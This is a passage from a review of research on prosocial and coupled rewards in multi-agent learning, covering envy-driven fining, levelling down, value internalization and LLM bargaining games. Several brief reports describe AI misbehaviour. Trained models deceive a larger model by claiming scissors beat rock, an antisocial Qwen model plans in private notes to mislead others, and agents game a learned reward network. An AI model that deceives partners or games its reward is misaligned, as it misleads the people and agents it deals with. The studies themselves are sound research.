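Guilty agents were also easy to exploit, which Hughes and colleagues list as a limitation of their method. They point out that guilt produced cooperation only when nearly every agent in the group had it. In Cleanup, an agent that cleans the river to help others who have few apples also feeds any free rider in the orchard. The calculation for the prisoner's dilemma suggested that inequity aversion would protect an agent, but in that game the agent has only one partner and can stop helping it.

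### Why fining pays

Hughes and colleagues got their best results with an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05. Suppose an agent with these weights has 10 points and its only partner has 20. Under the original Fehr-Schmidt formula, its utility is 10 − 5 × 10 = −40. The table shows how its utility would change after several events.

| Event | Own points | Partner's points | Agent's utility | Total points |
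|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | −40 | 30 |
| The agent picks an apple | 11 | 20 | −34 | 31 |
| The partner picks an apple | 10 | 21 | −45 | 31 |
| The agent fines the partner | 9 | −30 | 7.05 | −21 |

The fine leaves both agents with fewer points, but it raises the fining agent's utility by 47. To gain as much by picking apples, that agent would have to pick about eight while its partner picked none. With the same guilt weight, fining would still raise its utility in this example for any envy weight above about 0.3. According to Fehr and Schmidt's formula, if a player gives up 1 point to punish another and is still behind afterwards, the player gains when the punishment takes away more than (1 + α)/α points. For α = 5, the threshold is 1.2 points, and the beam takes away 50.

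The example simplifies the games that Hughes and colleagues used. Their agents compared running totals of reward that faded over time, so the effect of a fine wore off, and an agent that was fined could fine the other in return. Each agent also compared itself with four others. If all four had 20 points, fining one of them would raise the agent's utility by only about 7, because the agent would still be behind the other three.

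A penalty on differences shrinks when the worse-off agent gains or when the better-off agent loses, and it gives an agent no reason to prefer the first. Philosophers call the second levelling down. In the terms of the manipulation test, the beam lets an agent increase its training reward without helping anyone, and an envious agent has good reason to use it.

Hughes and colleagues observed levelling down in another game with separate rooms. One agent had twice as many apples as the other, and the poorer agent could press a button to remove all of the richer one's uneaten apples. Envious agents pressed it even though they got none of the apples. In Fehr and Schmidt's theory, a seller averse to inequality may similarly cancel a deal that gives the buyer most of the gains, leaving everyone with nothing. A seller who simply valued other people's payoffs would let the deal stand.

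Levelling down can get worse when agents differ in ability or pay. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Fairness over Equality*, using a version of Harvest in which five agents earned 0.5 points per apple and five earned 1.5. The beam removed its target from play for 25 steps instead of imposing a fine. Low-paid agents with inequity aversion stopped moving, leaving the apples to the high-paid ones. The researchers also trained agents with a social value orientation of 45°, which rewards earning as much as the others do on average. Of these, low-paid and high-paid agents fired about equally often, but the high-paid ones spent more time out of play. The researchers conclude that low-paid agents were targeting them to narrow the gap. In a 2026 rerun by Mohamed and colleagues, with equal pay and fines of 50 points, inequity-averse agents either almost stopped harvesting or fired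 at one another, and their group totals averaged −1,935 points.

Unequal payoffs can also lead to penalising the wrong agent. Demir and colleagues give the example of two prisoners, one of whom gets five extra years for a previous conviction whatever happens. If that prisoner betrays a partner who stays silent, the betrayer serves five years and the partner three. The partner would incur the guilt penalty for being better off, despite having been betrayed.

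Their remedy rescales each agent's running reward total relative to the highest and lowest values that total has reached so far. Combined with adjustable penalty weights and a way for agents to pass on information about others' rewards, this removed the difference in time out of play between low-reward and high-reward agents in Harvest. With the rescaled totals, agents no longer count higher rewards in themselves as an unfair lead. But when another agent is ahead on the new measure, an agent can still close the gap by lowering the other's total.

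### Punishment and cooperation

Harming an agent that is ahead may be worthwhile if it deters selfish behavior. Fehr and Schmidt reviewed experiments in which people could contribute to a shared fund, and found that 73% of the 1,042 participants contributed nothing in the final round. In an experiment that let people pay to punish each other, about 80% contributed everything. Most of the punishment was by cooperators against people who had contributed less.

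Fehr and Schmidt's model explains why a few people can have such a large effect. If punishing costs the punisher little enough, a single player with strong envy can credibly threaten to punish free riders, because doing so narrows the payoff gap that bothers that player. In the resulting equilibrium everyone contributes, even entirely selfish players, and nobody has to punish. The single envious agent that policed Harvest played a similar role.

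But each successful fine in Harvest destroyed 51 points, the value of 51 apples. Although the groups gathered many more apples, they lost so much reward to fines that Hughes and colleagues called the resulting cooperation "grossly inefficient". Learning agents don't start out knowing that others will punish them, so the threat of a fine has no effect until an agent has carried it out.

Punishment often leaves groups of people worse off overall too. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, tested its effects with 7,100 participants under 360 sets of conditions, varying features such as group size, number of rounds and whether players could talk. In the first wave of experiments, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what people had. Yet efficiency fell from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale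 where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes fully. Depending on the setting, the effect on efficiency ranged from a 43% improvement to a 44% reduction. In a second wave, punishment also raised contributions, but efficiency fell less, from 0.72 to 0.68, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Alsobay and colleagues report that the best predictor of how punishment would affect a group was whether its players could communicate.

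An envious agent can be useful to a group, but that doesn't show it cares about the group's members. Its penalty depends on who is ahead, regardless of how they got there. In Harvest, those who were ahead had often taken too many apples, so fining them also protected the resource. In the unequal version, agents were ahead because they earned more per apple.

### Combining altruism with fairness

One way to prevent levelling down is to make the agent's utility rise whenever its partner gains, while still favouring equal outcomes. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, used the following utility for two agents with positive returns:

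u = (a × own return^ρ + (1 − a) × partner's return^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight a sets how much the agent's own return counts. With ρ = 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted sum, and lower values of ρ make unequal returns count for less. The agent applies the same formula separately to negative returns and subtracts the result. The method uses agents' future rewards, so an agent that has just cleaned the river gets credit for the apples that grow later.

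The Cleanup experiments used a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. With these values, an agent with 10 points and a partner with 20 has a utility of about 16.4. If the agent fines the partner, the agent has 9 points and the partner has −30, and the agent's utility falls by about 21, to about −5. The same fine raised the inequity-averse agent's utility by about 47.

Wei and colleagues compared pairs of these agents with pairs of inequity-averse ones in a harder version of Cleanup, where the cleaning beam failed half the time. Both agents cleaned regularly in 9 of 10 training runs, compared with 2 of 10 for the inequity-averse pairs. Total reward per step was 0.31, compared with 0.14 for the inequity-averse pairs and 0.18 for agents trained on the pair's average reward. With a reliable beam, both agents cleaned in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for the inequity-averse pairs. In Harvest, Wei and colleagues'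 agents earned 0.72 per step and the inequity-averse agents earned 0.43, but this comparison appears to rest on a single training run for each method.

In Cleanup, making agents more altruistic by giving more weight to the partner's return increased the total amount of cleaning. Making them fairer by lowering ρ had little effect on that total but divided the work and the rewards more evenly. In Harvest with five agents, changing ρ made little difference until it reached an extreme value of −10.

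The remedy makes the agent somewhat easier to exploit. With a = 0.3, the partner's return has more than twice the weight of the agent's own when the two returns are equal, so the agent would accept a small loss to give its partner a gain half that size. It even prefers 10 points for itself and 20 for its partner to 15 each. Wei and colleagues tested only pairs of agents with the same preferences, and they note that their agents rarely punished free riders. A selfish partner could plausibly leave most of the cleaning to such an agent.

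### Guilt about one's own choices

Another approach penalises an agent for harm that results from its own decisions instead of for being ahead. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to set the size of this penalty using human data. In their game, two agents take turns choosing for both of them between a safe payment and a lottery with a 50% chance of a high or low payment. If the decider chooses the lottery, each agent gets a separate draw. The decider then trains on

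own payment − w × partner's shortfall

where the shortfall is how far the partner's payment falls below the lottery's average. There is no penalty if the partner does well or if the decider chooses the safe payment. In this formula w is the guilt weight, not a coupling weight.

The human data came from a brain-imaging study in which people played a similar game and regularly rated their happiness. Mehta and Shah estimated how much more a partner's bad result lowered people's happiness when they, rather than the partner, had made the choice. For 40 participants, the difference was 1.118, which they used as the guilt weight. The calculation used only choices, outcomes and happiness ratings, not brain activity, although the paper describes the method as neurally grounded.

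| Guilt weight | Share of safe choices | Average total return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.101 | 22.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.150 | 20.4 |
| 1 | 0.398 | 20.1 |
| 1.118 | 0.459 | 18.4 |
| People choosing for both | 0.484 | – |

The agents with the calibrated weight came closest to the human rate, but the experiment provides little support for the calibration. The standard error of the estimate was 7.39 (p = 0.44), so the data are compatible with all the other weights in the table, including zero. The estimate is also in points of happiness per bad outcome, whereas the agent's penalty multiplies a shortfall in payment, so there is no clear reason to use the same number for both. Each condition had only one training run, so the small difference between weights of 1 and 1.118 may be due to chance.

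The original researchers, Gädeke, Willems and colleagues (2026), found stronger evidence of guilt in people. In *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility*, they ran the experiment with one group outside the scanner and another inside it. In both groups, a partner's bad result reduced participants' happiness more when they had chosen the lottery themselves. A model of happiness that included responsibility also fit the ratings slightly better than one based on envy and guilt about unequal payments. In the scanned group, the two models explained 43% and 41% of the variation, respectively. These results give some support to basing guilt on an agent's choices instead of on gaps in reward.

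But guilt may not explain how often people chose the safe payment. Gädeke and colleagues found that people in the scanner took the lottery about as often when choosing for both players as when choosing only for themselves, so their caution could have been ordinary risk aversion. The artificial agents were not built to avoid risk, and without the guilt penalty they chose the safe payment only 10% of the time. Nearly all of their caution must therefore have come from the penalty.

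The penalty avoids levelling down, because lowering the partner's payment can never reduce the penalty. But an agent can escape it by avoiding risky choices, even when they would benefit its partner. Suppose the safe option pays each player 10 and the lottery pays each 32 or 2 with equal chance, an average of 17. Half the time the partner gets 2, which is 15 below that average, so the expected penalty with the calibrated weight is about 8.4. That reduces the lottery's value to the agent to about 8.6. The safe option carries no penalty and is worth 10, so the agent chooses it, and its partner gets 7 points less on average.

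## What remains when the coupling is removed or the partners change

Most of the agents described so far kept their coupled rewards throughout training and met only partners from their own population. Their helpfulness might have depended on both conditions. Baker tested whether agents still cooperate once the coupling is removed.

### A new sharing rule in every episode

Baker's method, randomised uncertain social preferences (RUSP), draws a new matrix at the start of each training episode. The matrix sets how much each agent's training reward depends on its own reward and on the other agents' rewards. The method first splits the agents into random groups, and only members of the same group share rewards. With two agents, half of the episodes have no sharing. In the other half, the method draws two random numbers between 0 and 1 for each agent, one for its own reward and one for its partner's,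 and scales them to add up to 1. For example, draws of 0.8 and 0.4 become shares of 2/3 and 1/3. The partner's share is then half the agent's own, which is a coupling weight of 1/2, the threshold for cooperation in Baker's prisoner's dilemma. Three quarters of such draws give a higher weight.

Each agent sees only a noisy reading of the matrix and a number indicating how noisy that reading is. The noise level varies independently between agents, so one may know that the two share rewards while the other has almost no idea. The uncertain agent can learn more from its partner's moves. Baker reasoned that an agent that cannot tell whether the other is a friend or a foe has to react to how cooperatively the other behaves.

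The agents trained on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 10% chance of ending after each round. Baker then tested them over ten rounds with reward sharing and noise set to zero, without telling them the number of rounds. Selfish learners always defected against copies of themselves. RUSP agents learned to cooperate with their copies, and they learned faster when training included more noise. They also defected more often against a program that always defects than against one that always cooperates, so their cooperation depended on how their partner played.

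In another version, the agents in a group shared rewards almost equally. Without noise, these agents never learned to reciprocate, even by a standard that required only one more defection in ten rounds against the constant defector than against the constant cooperator. This is probably because they had no reason to pay attention to their partners. Each agent knew that its coupling weight was either about 1, which made cooperating the better choice whatever its partner did, or 0, as it was in the evaluation.

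The agents also needed different information. When both received the same noisy reading, they ended up defecting. When their readings differed but were equally reliable, they cooperated with each other, and often kept cooperating with the constant defector too.

### Care or a learned strategy

In the evaluation, each agent earns only its own reward, and the matrix it observes shows this. A selfish agent still has good reason to cooperate if it has learned to expect reciprocity. For example, a tit-for-tat partner cooperates first and then copies the agent's previous move. With this partner, an agent that always cooperates earns 2 points a round, or 20 in a training episode of average length, while one that always defects earns 4 points in the first round and nothing afterwards.

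The games against the constant cooperator may not be better evidence of care, even though a selfish agent could earn 4 points a round by exploiting that partner. A constant cooperator behaves exactly like a tit-for-tat player until someone defects against it. Defecting to find out which one it is loses 2 points against tit-for-tat, and far more against a partner that never forgives. If unconditional cooperators were rare in training, a selfish agent might never have learned to look for them.

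Baker's other findings also fit a learned strategy better than care. In later experiments, Baker let some agents gain from others' losses during training, and this made them learn to track reputations much more reliably. Rewarding agents for harming others probably doesn't teach them to care about others, but it gives them more reason to watch whom they are dealing with. In Oasis, a survival game with enough food for two of its three agents, RUSP training led to fewer deaths overall. But up to 90% of the deaths were of a single agent, because the other two formed a coalition and mostly kept it away from the food.

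Announcing the final round could separate the two explanations. A strategist would then have no future cooperation to protect and would defect, while an agent that cared enough about its partner would still cooperate. Baker's agents never knew which round was the last. They continued to cooperate without the coupling and could defend themselves against a defector, but they could have done both without valuing the partner's reward.

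Reciprocity was also less reliable in more complicated settings. In a three-player version, agents usually defected against a constant defector that they had only watched play others. When they had to remember which of two players had treated them well earlier, they favoured the cooperative one, but far from perfectly. In Cleanup and Harvest, RUSP agents achieved high group rewards with or without noise. Baker did not pair them with free riders in those two environments, so the results do not show whether they could resist exploitation.

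### Replacing the reward with an internal one

Baker's agents did not keep learning during the evaluation. An agent that keeps learning after its reward for helping ends may stop helping altogether. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) studied this problem with a simulated caregiver that rewards an agent for a while and then leaves.

In the basic task, an agent navigates a small grid with a green square and three obstacles. It loses 0.045 points for each step forward, and the caregiver gives it 0.4 points when it reaches the square. Once the caregiver leaves, only the penalty remains. An ordinary reinforcement learner that had learned to reach the square soon stopped doing so.

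Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's solution is a second neural network that learns to predict the caregiver's reward from the current state and the agent's action. While the caregiver is present, the agent stores the rewards it receives and uses them to train this network. Afterwards, the network's predictions take the place of the missing rewards:

training reward = cost of moving + caregiver's reward (while present) or predicted reward (once absent)

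With this internal reward, agents went on reaching the square as often as agents whose caregiver had stayed.

The internal reward also helped in unfamiliar layouts. Agents first learned with one obstacle, then faced five without a caregiver. Those that kept learning from the internal reward did significantly better than those whose policies were frozen, and about as well as agents that received the caregiver's real reward in the new layouts. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a reward can be easier to carry over than a policy, because the reward network has to evaluate only one action at a time, while the policy has to produce a whole sequence of actions that works in the new layout.

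They then applied the method to helping. A boulder blocked another agent's path to a green square, and only the learner could move it. The caregiver rewarded the learner when the other agent reached the square. After the caregiver left, ordinary learners stopped helping, while those with an internal reward kept clearing the path in newly generated grids.

This is a successful but narrow transfer to new situations. The partner was always the same simple program with the same goal, so the experiment did not test whether the learner would help a different partner or recognise another kind of need. The coupling also remained, because it had moved from the caregiver's feedback into the learner's own reward network, which continued to reward the partner's success.

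That network can be wrong, and the agent can exploit its errors. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained it on one twelfth as much data, the agents' internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but they reached the square less often. Some had learned to move in loops that the network scored highly. An agent that has internalised a reward for helping could fail the manipulation test in the same way, even without access to its partner's signal, by finding situations that its own network wrongly scores as help.

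The result also depends on what the caregiver rewards. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a caregiver might naturally praise the learner for moving the boulder, since that completes the learner's part of the task. Their learner would then treat moving boulders as the goal. It could not infer that the caregiver approved only because the boulder was in someone's way.

### Selfish learners with varied partners

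*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of multi-agent games with standard test scenarios, focuses on unfamiliar partners. The agents being tested know the game but have never met some or all of the other players and cannot train with them.

Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used these scenarios in a study that is easy to mistake for a test of coupled agents. They first trained a population with different social value orientations (SVOs), using the formula

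u = cos θ × own reward + sin θ × average reward of the others

where θ is the agent's SVO. This is a weighted sum with a coupling weight of tan θ, unlike the target angle in McKee's experiments. In the two-player games, the SVOs were −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, equivalent to weights of about −0.27, 0, 1.7 and 3.7. The researchers then froze these agents, which they call SVO bots, and trained a new agent to play with them. The new agent was entirely selfish. It was this agent, and not the bots, that faced the unfamiliar partners in Melting Pot.

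The table compares it with a selfish agent trained against selfish bots, with the selfish bots themselves, and with agents trained directly on the test scenarios. In each scenario, the agent that earned the most for itself scores 1 and the one that earned the least scores 0.

| Game | Trained with SVO bots | Trained with selfish bots | Selfish bots | Trained on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.988 |
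| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.958 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.754 | 1.000 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.660 | 0.900 |

Training with SVO bots gave no clear advantage in any of these games. Its largest lead over training with selfish bots was 0.02, in the Stag Hunt. In Externality Mushrooms, adding earlier, less skilled versions of the bots as training partners helped much more, raising the scores to 0.764 with SVO bots and 0.846 with selfish ones.

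In the Stag Hunt, the agent trained with SVO bots tended to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In Chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome, it tended to give way to defectors and take advantage of cooperators. Experience with varied partners had taught it to recognise what kind of player it faced, and in both games it used that knowledge to serve its own interests.

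In the prisoner's dilemma, the selfish learner trained with the bots defected against all of them. The payoffs put the two thresholds for cooperation at weights of 2/3 and 1/4. The bots with SVOs of 60° and 75° are above both thresholds and the other two are below both, so none of them has an immediate incentive to adjust to its partner. Madhushani and colleagues found that the bots learned to cooperate or defect unconditionally, and the best response to either is to defect. The selfish learner learned to take advantage of the strongly coupled bots' cooperation, which suggests that these bots would do badly in the exploitation test, although the researchers did not test them with unfamiliar partners.

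### Language models trained on summed rewards

Language models start with far more knowledge of people than a network trained from scratch in a grid world, so they might handle selfish partners better. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested this by training the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct in games including Trust-and-Split, a bargaining game.

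In each round of that game, two players divide ten coins. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values each at 1. The players exchange messages, then each proposes how many coins to take. If the proposals add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them. The pair does best when both players are honest about their hands and all ten coins go to the one who values them more. Each player then averages 50 points a round, because each has the winning hand half the time. If both always ask for everything, they split the coins equally and average 27.5.

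The researchers compared three ways of training the model. The selfish version was trained on its own reward, and the summed-reward version was trained on the sum of both players' rewards (a coupling weight of 1). The third version used Advantage Alignment, which makes the effect of the partner's reward depend on how the agent has fared so far.

An advantage measures how much better an action turned out than expected. Ordinary training reinforces an action at step t in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A. Advantage Alignment reinforces it in proportion to

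A(t) + βγ × B(t) × Σ γ^(t−k) A(k)

where B is the partner's advantage, the sum runs over all earlier steps k, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the extra term. The factor that multiplies B(t) works like a coupling weight that changes during the game. In Trust-and-Split, β was 2 and γ was 0.96. If the discounted sum of the agent's past advantages is 0.5, the weight is about 1, and training reinforces actions that benefit the partner. If the sum is −0.5, the weight is about −1, and training reinforces actions that hurt it. The method needs the partner's advantages during training, but the finished model plays without them.

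The table gives the average points per round in Trust-and-Split.

| Agent | Partner | Agent's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed-reward | Summed-reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed-reward | Selfish | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Selfish | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed-reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

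The summed-reward models scored close to the maximum when paired with each other. With selfish partners they earned 17.5 points, but would have earned 27.5 if they had been selfish too. As in Baker's game, the pair's combined score was still higher than that of two selfish players (68.1 points against 55), but a partner that is still learning has a strong incentive to stay selfish. The summed-reward models had also trained only with cooperative partners, and Baker had warned that agents trained this way would have no reliable response to a defector.

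The Advantage Alignment models lost little to selfish partners. Piche and colleagues also trained new selfish models against models whose weights were frozen. The new models learned to cooperate with a frozen Advantage Alignment model, but learned to cheat GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model running with low reasoning effort. They sometimes did this by claiming that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the resulting split.

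In two of the eight Trust-and-Split training runs, however, Advantage Alignment produced models that always took as much as they could. Those runs lower the average score for pairs of Advantage Alignment models, which would otherwise be about 46 points. They could also explain why the models appear to exploit summed-reward partners. If the two greedy models did as well against such partners as ordinary selfish models do, the other six would have averaged about 43 points and their partners about 44. But in a similar game without messages, Advantage Alignment models earned 134 points against a program that always cooperated, while the program earned 103. Two greedy runs could not account for a gap that large, so at least some of the models were taking advantage of a partner that never retaliated.

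Advantage Alignment therefore does better than summed rewards in the exploitation test, but its models help only if they are doing well themselves. The training method also didn't transfer easily to another model family. When the researchers applied the same settings to Olmo3 7B, all three training runs broke down and the model's outputs became malformed.

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) summarises earlier experiments that found a similar tension in language models, where ethical constraints encouraged cooperation but could also make the models easier for selfish agents to exploit. There is also little evidence that moral training carries over to very different situations. *MoralReason* (2025) notes that models trained on moral rewards by Tennant and colleagues in 2024 applied what they had learned to other games, but argues that those games were too similar to the training games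 to show that the models had generalised.

### Models that expect the best of people

In *Social Priors* (October 2026), Kumar, Eilender and Anderson tested language models with a wider range of partners, without coupling any rewards. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on more than 12,000 synthetic documents each, including news articles, policy briefs and forum threads, that described why people use AI assistants. Most users wanted to help others in the prosocial version and to exploit others in the antisocial version. The documents otherwise covered the same tasks and settings.

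The researchers then had the models play a trust game. The model starts with $10 and decides how much to send to another player. The amount sent triples, and the other player may return some of it. The prompt described the other player as a person, a regular user of AI assistants or an AI agent. Of these, the training documents had been about only users of AI assistants.

The prosocial models predicted higher returns from all three kinds of partner than the antisocial models did. They also sent more to people and AI users, with a smaller difference for AI agents. This suggests that the documents changed the models' responses to partners the documents had not described. But the antisocial models also sent more than the original Qwen model, which had not been trained on either set of documents. They sent an unfamiliar AI agent $5.29, while the original sent $1.04. So some of the apparent generosity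 must have come from the training process or from something the two sets of documents had in common.

Sending money in this game can also be an investment. A variant in which the other player cannot return anything removes that motive. In that variant, the prosocial models gave more to AI users on average than the antisocial models did, although the antisocial models' giving varied widely between training runs. The original model gave nothing.

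As a simple test of exploitation, Kumar and colleagues also showed the models records of how the other player had treated previous partners. After seeing three exchanges in which that player had returned little, neither the prosocial nor the antisocial models sent any money. After seeing ten such exchanges, the prosocial models sent a person $4.30 and the antisocial models sent $0.08. Oddly, more evidence of exploitation made the prosocial models more generous. The original model sent $3.93 after seeing ten exchanges, so most of this weakness probably predates the prosocial training.

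The researchers repeated the experiments with a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct. Its prosocial version also sent more money to an unfamiliar person than its antisocial version ($3.40 versus $1.10), but several other results differed. One comparison used a random device instead of a person to decide how much money came back. Another used a simulated fishery in which five agents share a lake that starts with 100 tons of fish. The fish they leave each month double, up to 100 tons. A group succeeds if it reaches the twelfth month with enough fish remaining.

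| Test | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Return expected from an unfamiliar person | Prosocial higher | Antisocial slightly higher ($13.20 against $12.60) |
| Sent to a device with an exploitative record | Prosocial $5.40, antisocial $7.20 | Prosocial $6.50, antisocial $3.50 |
| Fishery, five original models | 5 of 5 succeeded | 3 of 5 succeeded |
| Fishery, five prosocial models | 6 of 15 succeeded | 0 of 15 succeeded |
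| Fishery, one prosocial and four original models | 14 of 15 succeeded | 7 of 15 succeeded |
| Fishery, one antisocial and four original models | 0 of 15 succeeded | 0 of 15 succeeded |

In both families, groups of prosocial models managed the fishery worse than groups of original models. A good opinion of people evidently did not give the models the restraint or coordination the task required. Part of the problem may have been that training on documents sometimes made the models answer in the wrong format. The Qwen models received extra training to reduce these errors before the fishery test, but the OLMo models did not, which makes the two families harder to compare.

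The harm done by a single antisocial model was more consistent. In the Qwen groups, that model took an average of 23 tons in the first month, when an equal and sustainable share was 10. Its private notes from that month always included a plan to mislead the others. A lone prosocial Qwen model took about as much as its neighbours, so its group did no better than a group of only original models.

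## Agents that must infer how the other is doing

Nearly all the coupled agents described so far received their partners' rewards from the simulation as a number. Outside a simulation, an agent has to estimate how its partner is doing from what the partner does and what happens to it. Coupling then requires both a good estimate and a reward that depends on it, and either can fail separately. Psychologists similarly distinguish cognitive empathy, which is knowing another's state, from affective empathy, which is having one's own state changed by it.

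### Coupling through bodily needs

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested these two parts separately. Their agents are homeostatic, meaning that their rewards come from keeping an internal variable, in this case energy, near a set point. An agent's drive measures how far it is from the set point, and its reward is the amount by which the drive falls:

reward = β × (drive before − drive after)

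where β is a scaling constant. Food is therefore rewarding to a hungry agent and worth nothing, or less than nothing, to a full one. To couple two agents, the researchers added half of the partner's drive to the agent's own:

D = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

This is a coupling weight of 0.5, applied to need.

The simplest game imitates experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. Only one agent, the Possessor, has food. At each step it either eats or passes food to the Partner, which cannot act. Each agent's energy is either high or low. A high-energy agent that gets no food has a 10% chance of dropping to low, where it stays until it eats. The episode ends if either agent spends ten steps in a row at low energy.

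An agent's drive is 2.94 higher at low energy than at high energy. Suppose the Possessor's energy is high and the Partner's is low. Passing food lowers the Partner's drive by 2.94, which lowers the coupled drive by 1.47. The Possessor also takes a 10% risk of its own drive rising by 2.94, an expected increase of 0.29. Passing therefore gives the coupled agent a higher expected immediate reward than eating, and would do so with any weight above 0.1 on the Partner's drive. For an uncoupled agent, passing only lowers the expected immediate reward.

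Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor.

| Condition | Observes the Partner's energy | Partner's drive counts | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passed food, and episodes stayed short |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Rarely passed food, and episodes stayed short |
| Affective | No | Yes | Passed food often, and both agents usually survived |
| Full | Yes | Yes | Passed food more selectively, and both agents usually survived |

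Observing the Partner's need made no difference on its own, and could hardly have done so in this game, because the Partner can never help the Possessor in return. A selfish Possessor also loses nothing when the Partner starves and the episode ends, since an agent that stays at its set point earns no further reward.

Affective agents, which were affected by the Partner's condition but did not observe it, helped indiscriminately. This mattered more in a second game, where the Possessor had to carry food along a row of five squares and too much energy was as bad as too little. Affective agents kept the Partner alive in this game but fed it at widely varying energy levels.

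In a third game, both agents moved around a field, and an agent that ran low on energy or had an accident could not move until the other fed it. Coupled agents learned to bring food to an immobile partner, while uncoupled agents did not. But both agents in each pair had the same coupling and the same network, so neither ever faced a partner that accepted food without giving any back.

### Prediction without concern

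Knowing what a partner will do could be more useful when the partner can respond. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) studied this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Active inference is a framework from neuroscience, but in this game the agents in effect choose actions by expected payoff, weighting their own by 1 − λ and their partner's by λ. They also predict the partner's next move from the history of play.

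With payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the threshold for cooperating with a cooperator is a coupling weight of 2/3, or λ = 0.4. When λ was 0, giving the agents a better model of their opponent did not make them cooperate. Cooperation lasted only when both agents had a high enough λ. When only one did, the other exploited it, so this kind of concern fails the exploitation test even when the agent can predict its partner's moves.

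Predicting how a partner will act can still support cooperation when the partner can reward it. Albarracin and colleagues found that planning further ahead greatly increased cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner, which returns cooperation. The self-interested agents of Weis and colleagues also learned to cooperate by working out what kind of opponent they faced. The Possessor, however, had no such reason to feed a helpless Partner.

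### Reading need from expressions

The Possessor in the first experiments either observed the Partner's true energy or had a reward that depended on it. Yoshida and Man then removed this access. Each agent instead displayed an "emotional expression", a list of five numbers that a fixed, random neural network computed from its energy. Both agents had the same network, as animals of one species might share facial expressions.

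The Possessor could compare its own expressions with its own energy, so it trained a second network, a decoder, to recover the energy from the expression. It then applied the decoder to the Partner's expression and used the result in place of the Partner's true energy. The table shows how many steps both agents survived in the game with five squares. Ranges cover the results from two ways of showing the Partner's expression to the agent.

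| Decoder | Cognitive | Affective | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 342–356 | 2,147 | 2,625–2,812 |
| Untrained | 295–368 | 1,628 | 1,125–1,182 |

A Partner that starts at its set point and never eats lasts about 333 steps, so the cognitive agents seem to have let it starve. Coupled agents with a trained decoder kept it alive much longer.

Surprisingly, the agents in the second row kept the Partner alive at least three times as long as the cognitive agents did, even though they were coupled to an arbitrary number that an untrained decoder produced from the Partner's expression. Yoshida and Man did not explain this. Perhaps a random function of energy often happens to fall as energy rises, so that feeding the Partner earns a reward by accident. The results varied greatly between runs, which would be expected if this happened in only some of them. Whatever the explanation, a partner's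 survival is weak evidence that the agent's signal measures the partner's need.

The decoder also works only if both agents express the same state in the same way. The Possessor would misread a Partner that expressed its states differently, and would feed one that displayed hunger without being hungry.

### Judging others by one's own rewards

Mohamed and colleagues had agents infer how others were doing from events instead of expressions. During training, each agent receives a record of what every other agent observed and did, but not of the rewards it earned. The agent estimates those rewards by applying its learned model of its own reward to the records. Every observation is centred on the agent it belongs to, so another agent's record of eating an apple looks much like the estimating agent's own. The researchers call these estimates self-referenced.

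The method still requires more access than people have, because nobody can look through another person's eyes. It also depends on the agent's own experience staying varied. An agent that only cleans the river could forget that apples are rewarding, so each agent stores its past rewarded moments and continues to train on them.

The estimates then replace true rewards in ordinary social preferences. The researchers tried several, including inequity aversion, which penalises gaps between agents' running totals, and a benevolent preference, which adds the others' average total to the agent's own reward. They also tried two ways of using the estimates. One changes the agent's reward. The other leaves the reward alone and changes how strongly training reinforces each action, so that an action gains credit when others do better than expected.

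A running total counts only past rewards, so an agent that has just cleaned the river looks badly off even though apples are about to grow for it. Some versions therefore include a look-ahead. The agent applies the value network that estimates its own future return to the other agent's latest observation, then adds the result to the other agent's running total.

### Results in three games

Two of the games were versions of Cleanup and Harvest. The third, Escape Room, has five agents that choose at each step to stay put, pull a lever or go to a door. An agent that pulls the lever loses 1 point. Opening the door takes three or more agents pulling at once, and each agent that is at the door when this happens gets 10 points. The best possible total is 17 points, with two agents earning 10 each and three losing 1 each.

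The table shows each group's total return and the average return of its poorest agent. The benevolent agents with estimated rewards used the estimates to weight the training updates. The inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards used the estimates in the reward, with the look-ahead.

| Agents | Escape Room total | Clean Up total | Clean Up poorest | Commons Harvest total | Commons Harvest poorest |
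|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −0.3 | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
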